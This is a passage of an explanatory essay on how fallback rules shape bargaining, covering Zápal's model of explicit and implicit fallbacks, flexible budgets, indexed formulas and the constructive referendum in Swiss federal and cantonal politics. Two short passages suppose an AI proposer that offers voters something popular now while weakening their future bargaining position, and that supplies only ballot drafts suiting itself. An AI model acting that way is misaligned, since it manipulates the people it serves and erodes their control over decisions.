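Most laws become the fallback for the next decision by staying in force. Zápal (2012), in *Explicit and implicit status-quo determination in dynamic bargaining*, calls this an implicit fallback and compares it with an explicit one, where each decision sets both a current policy and a fallback for next time, which may differ. A temporary tax cut has an explicit fallback because it sets one rate for now and another for when it expires.

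In Zápal's model, a chair makes every proposal and a second member can only accept or reject it. In some years both want the same policy, and in others they disagree. They know which kind of year it is, but not which kind next year will be. Under the explicit rule, if the second member rejects a proposal, the existing fallback applies this year and carries over to the next.

Suppose both members want a budget of 100 in years of agreement, while in years of disagreement the chair wants 80 and the second member wants 120. Both kinds of year are equally likely, and next year counts half as much as this one. Each member's loss is the squared difference between the actual budget and the one that member wants. Zápal's results then imply the following budgets.

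| Starting fallback | Rule | Years of agreement | Years of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | Implicit | 104 | 104 |
| 104 | Explicit | 100 | Moves toward 100 |
| 80 | Implicit | 95 | 80 until the first year of agreement, then 95 |
| 80 | Explicit | 100 | 80 |

Under the implicit rule, the budget gets stuck at 104 or 95 even in years when both members want 100, because they worry about the next fallback, as in Dziuda and Loeper's model. The explicit rule removes this problem by letting them spend 100 this year and set a different fallback for next year. Zápal proves that they always spend 100 when both want to.

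But the second member gains from getting 100 now, so the chair asks for a worse fallback in return. If this goes on long enough, the second member loses all bargaining power and the chair gets 80 in every year of disagreement. In Zápal's simulations, some committees reach this point and others settle on a lasting compromise. For some starting points, the outcome depends only on whether the first year is one of agreement.

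The explicit rule never leaves the chair worse off or the second member better off. Their combined loss is lower under the explicit rule if the starting fallback is moderate, but about 14 percent higher in this example if the starting fallback is 80.

Zápal applies the model to the committee that sets American interest rates, whose decisions used to include a hint about the likely direction of the next change. If members treated that hint as a fallback, it could have helped them agree while keeping the chair dominant. The hint did not legally bind the next meeting, so reading it as a fallback is an interpretation.

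Voters facing a single AI proposer would be in the second member's position. The AI could offer them something popular today with a clause that weakens their bargaining position later. Voters who think mainly about today would accept even worse terms than Zápal's second member does. Voting separately on the policy and the next fallback would make this harder, but would also prevent some bargains that benefit both sides.

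### Flexible budgets

In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (2017), Zápal, Bowen, Chen and Hülya Eraslan looked for rules that avoid both gridlock and sudden changes when power changes hands. Their basic model has two parties and two years. Each year, one party is chosen at random to propose a budget, which needs both parties' consent. Both parties know how their preferences will change. A sequence of budgets is efficient if no other sequence would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

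Suppose one party wants to spend 100 this year and 60 next year, while the other wants 140 and 100. Meeting halfway in both years would mean spending 120 this year and 80 next year. With symmetric preferences, three kinds of program would lead to the following spending next year.

| What they adopt this year | Next year, if the thriftier party proposes | Next year, if the other party proposes |
|---|---|---|
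| 120 for one year only | 60 | 100 |
| 120 permanently | 80 | 100 |
| 80 permanently, plus 40 for one year | 80 | 80 |

The combination works because 80 lies between what the parties will want next year. One will refuse to spend more and the other will refuse to spend less, so it no longer matters who proposes. If the parties were instead going to want more spending next year than this year, they could adopt a permanent budget of 120 and cut it by 40 for the first year. Governments make this kind of temporary cut when they furlough staff.

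With three years, the parties need a separate fallback for each future year, so one permanent amount and one temporary amount are no longer enough. They can set these fallbacks by giving parts of the budget different end dates. For budgets of 120, 80 and 70, they would adopt 70 permanently, 10 for two years and 40 for one.

End dates also fail if the parties can't predict how their wishes will change. They then need a rule that sets an amount for every possible situation, such as one budget for a recession and another for a boom. Bowen and Chen's group prove that such a rule is efficient over any number of years, but only if it covers everything that affects what the parties want. They give the mood of the electorate as an example of something no rule could cover.

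Efficiency is also a modest standard. Giving one party exactly what it wants every year is efficient, since any change would hurt that party. The outcome in which Zápal's chair takes 80 in every year of disagreement is efficient too. An explicit fallback can therefore eliminate waste and still leave voters with very little.

### Fallbacks set by formula

Rules that adjust to circumstances are very old. Bowen and Chen mention that tax rates in ancient Egypt depended on how far the Nile had flooded that year. In Canada, the maximum number of weeks someone can draw unemployment benefits depends on the local unemployment rate. In the United States, certain unemployment indicators have automatically triggered extra benefits in recessions since 1971.

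For budgets, the simplest formula is last year's spending adjusted for inflation. It prevents the erosion that hurt Oregon's schools under the safety net, but it provides too much or too little if people's needs change at a different rate from prices.

Suppose a school board wants to spend as much as possible and can levy the fallback without a vote. Voters' ideal budget and the actual budget both start at 100, and prices rise by 3 percent a year. If enrollment is falling, the ideal budget might grow by only 1 percent a year, reaching 110 after ten years. The formula, which tracks prices, allows the board to spend 134 by then. As under the safety net, voters can't force spending down.

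If the number of students is rising, the median voter's ideal budget might grow by 5 percent a year. The formula then sets the fallback slightly too low, which the board can use as a threat. But each budget the board wins becomes the base for the next year's fallback, so the threat never gets large. In this example, the budget stays within about 2 percent of that ideal.

If the formula instead starts from a fixed year, then after ten years of growth at 5 percent the ideal is 163 and a fallback indexed only to prices is 134, so the board can get about 191. Using last year's spending as the base therefore fixes a fallback that is too low but not one that is too high. A formula based on the number of students would help with both, until something else changed, such as the cost of teaching each student.

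The choice of index also matters, because a proposer who can redefine "students" or "inflation" can move the fallback without a vote, much like the agency that chose its own fallback. One remedy is to have the formula expire every ten years or so, so that somebody has to defend it. The formula would then need a fallback of its own, and the last amount paid seems safer than zero.

### Letting opponents write the alternative

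A constructive referendum lets opponents of a law put their own version on the ballot beside it. Voters can then reject the official text without having to settle for the old law.

In the school-budget model, this almost eliminates the agency's power. Suppose the fallback is zero and the agency proposes 120. Opponents who want to spend only 60 can offer 81, which the median voter prefers to 120. If the agency expects this, the best it can do is propose 100, because no alternative beats that. Voters would get what they want even with the worst possible fallback, provided somebody can write an alternative and collect the signatures.

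In a 1993 lecture, *Das Entscheidungsverfahren beim Konstruktiven Referendum*, Longchamp argued for the constructive referendum on grounds of responsibility. In an ordinary referendum, opponents of a law only have to discredit the government's arguments. Groups with opposite objections can defeat the law together without having to say what should replace it. If opponents had to present a text, voters could judge that too.

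This complaint is fair when a campaign wants a better law but never says which one, and less fair when people prefer the old law, since they have already said what they want. Longchamp also thought the new procedure would do little unless it replaced the ordinary referendum, because groups that only wanted to block a law would keep using the referendum.

Longchamp described two kinds of ballot. On the first, voters can reject both the official text and the alternative and keep the old law, and a further question decides between the texts if both win a majority. On the second, voters choose between the two texts, and the official one applies unless the alternative wins. The second ballot guarantees a new law the day after the vote, but it makes the official text the fallback, so voters can no longer keep the old law. Longchamp would use it only where a new law is necessary, for example because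 the constitution requires one.

### Why the Swiss said no to it

The Swiss Social Democrats proposed a constructive referendum at the federal level. It would have let 50,000 voters or eight cantons put a counterproposal on the ballot if at least 5 percent of the members of one chamber had supported it. On 24 September 2000, 65.9 percent of voters rejected the proposal, and no canton accepted it, according to Menzi's (2010) *Volk will nicht mehr Rechte*. Even Social Democratic sympathizers were evenly split. Opponents warned that people would choose only the parts of a compromise they liked, and many No voters found the idea too complicated.

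Cédric Wermuth, a Social Democratic member of parliament, later tried again, as Bühlmann (2025) describes in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*. A committee of the lower chamber supported his plan by 15 votes to 10, but the upper chamber's committee opposed it in June 2020 by 10 to 0, with two abstentions. The members of the upper chamber's committee argued that finding a workable compromise was parliament's job. They also thought that interest groups would benefit more than ordinary citizens, because drafting a law takes expertise. The lower chamber rejected the plan in June 2021 by 109 to 82.

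Wermuth's best example was the e-ID, which voters had rejected three months earlier. Wermuth argued that the country would have lost no time if opponents had been able to put a state e-ID on the same ballot. At best, voters would have approved one in March 2021 instead of September 2025. But opponents would have had to write the law within the time allowed for collecting signatures, while officials later spent 16 months on the first consultation and draft alone. AI could make the drafting much faster, and it weakens the argument about expertise, but opponents could not have used it to find out which version a majority wanted.

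In the same debate, Beat Walti, a member from Zurich, recalled a vote on hospital funding with thirty or more possible answers. Wermuth replied with a remark from Bern that the Swiss make harder strategic decisions every day when they play Jass, a popular card game.

### What happened in Zurich and Bern

Both cantons have tried the constructive referendum, with very different results. Zurich introduced it in 2006 and required only 3,000 signatures. Opponents filed eight counterproposals in about five and a half years. By autumn 2011, voters had decided on five and rejected them all, according to *Beschluss des Kantonsrates über die parlamentarische Initiative KR-Nr. 323/2009 von Willy Germann* (2011), a report by the Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden, a committee of the cantonal parliament.

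Two of the five concerned a tax law that parliament had passed in March 2009. After a court case, voters rejected the law and both alternatives in May 2011. The procedure was meant to save the time needed to redraft a law after voters reject it, but in this case it took more than two years and left the canton with the old law.

That ballot had six questions, one on each text and one on each pair of texts. With *n* texts the number is

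$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2},$$

which is 10 for four texts and 55 for ten. If AI made counterproposals easy to write, this format would soon become unworkable. But the six questions only compare every pair among four options, counting the old law. Asking voters to rank the four options would collect the same information in one question. Voters would still have to understand every text, so a ballot would need some limit on their number, such as more signatures or the support in parliament that the federal proposal required.

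Zurich's cantonal government conceded that these might be early difficulties, but it still recommended abolition. It complained, among other things, that parliament could not revise its own bill after seeing a counterproposal or answer with a better one. Voters abolished the procedure in 2012.

In Bern, by contrast, citizens' proposals won seven of eleven votes, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Konstruktives Referendum* (2022). A proposal there needs 10,000 signatures, even though Bern has fewer inhabitants than Zurich. This requirement may discourage proposals with little chance of winning. Nidwalden has a similar procedure. In Glarus, where citizens pass laws at an open-air assembly, a single voter can propose an amendment.

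Bern's parliament could keep such proposals off the ballot by adding a variant of its own to a bill, because the constitution then barred citizens from adding theirs. Members of parliament called this a *Buebetrickli*, a schoolboy's trick. Trechsel (2019), in *Gutachten vom 13. November 2019 zuhanden der SAK des Kantons Bern*, examined all eight bills since 1995 for which parliament had voted on such a variant. In six of them, the apparent motive was to block a citizens' proposal.

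Parliament adopted the variant in five cases, and its main bill took effect in four of them. No variant ever beat the main bill in a popular vote, according to *Parlamentarische Initiative* (2020), a report by the responsible parliamentary committee, the Kommission für Staatspolitik und Aussenbeziehungen (SAK). One would expect this if parliament chose variants to occupy a place on the ballot, but a few cases can't prove it, especially since two of the bills never faced a vote.

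In May 2022, the canton voted on whether a citizens' proposal should displace parliament's variant instead. In the city of Bern, 90 percent voted Yes, according to the Stadt Bern (2022). Trechsel pointed out that even this change would leave a gap, because citizens can't add a proposal at all if 100 of the 160 members of parliament make a popular vote mandatory. An AI system that supplied several drafts for the same ballot could likewise offer voters only versions that suited it, so alternatives protect voters only if someone other than the proposer can write one.

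### Four rules compared

The table assumes that the proposer can't change the reversion rule and that voters can't add an alternative. "Provisional effect" means that a new law applies at once and lapses if voters later reject it. If the vote comes after six months and the new law is better or worse than the old one by 10 a year, applying it early gains or loses about 5. The loss can be much larger if the law does something irreversible.

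| Rule | Cost of a mistaken veto | Proposer's leverage | Risk of outdated law | Protection against a harmful proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old law stays | Low at first, high if no redraft follows | Low while the old law works, higher as it ages | High | Strong |
| Expiry | High if people depend on the law | High for essential laws, low for laws few would miss | Low if renewal involves a real review | Weak for essential laws |
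| Indexed continuation | Low while the formula fits | Low, unless the formula falls behind or the proposer controls the index | Moderate, since prices are only one thing that changes | Strong against new spending, weak against spending the formula already allows |
| Provisional effect until the vote | Loss of a law already in use, and of the old one too if it does not return | Moderate, since people may have adapted to the new law | Low for the matters it covers | Late, and weak against irreversible harm |
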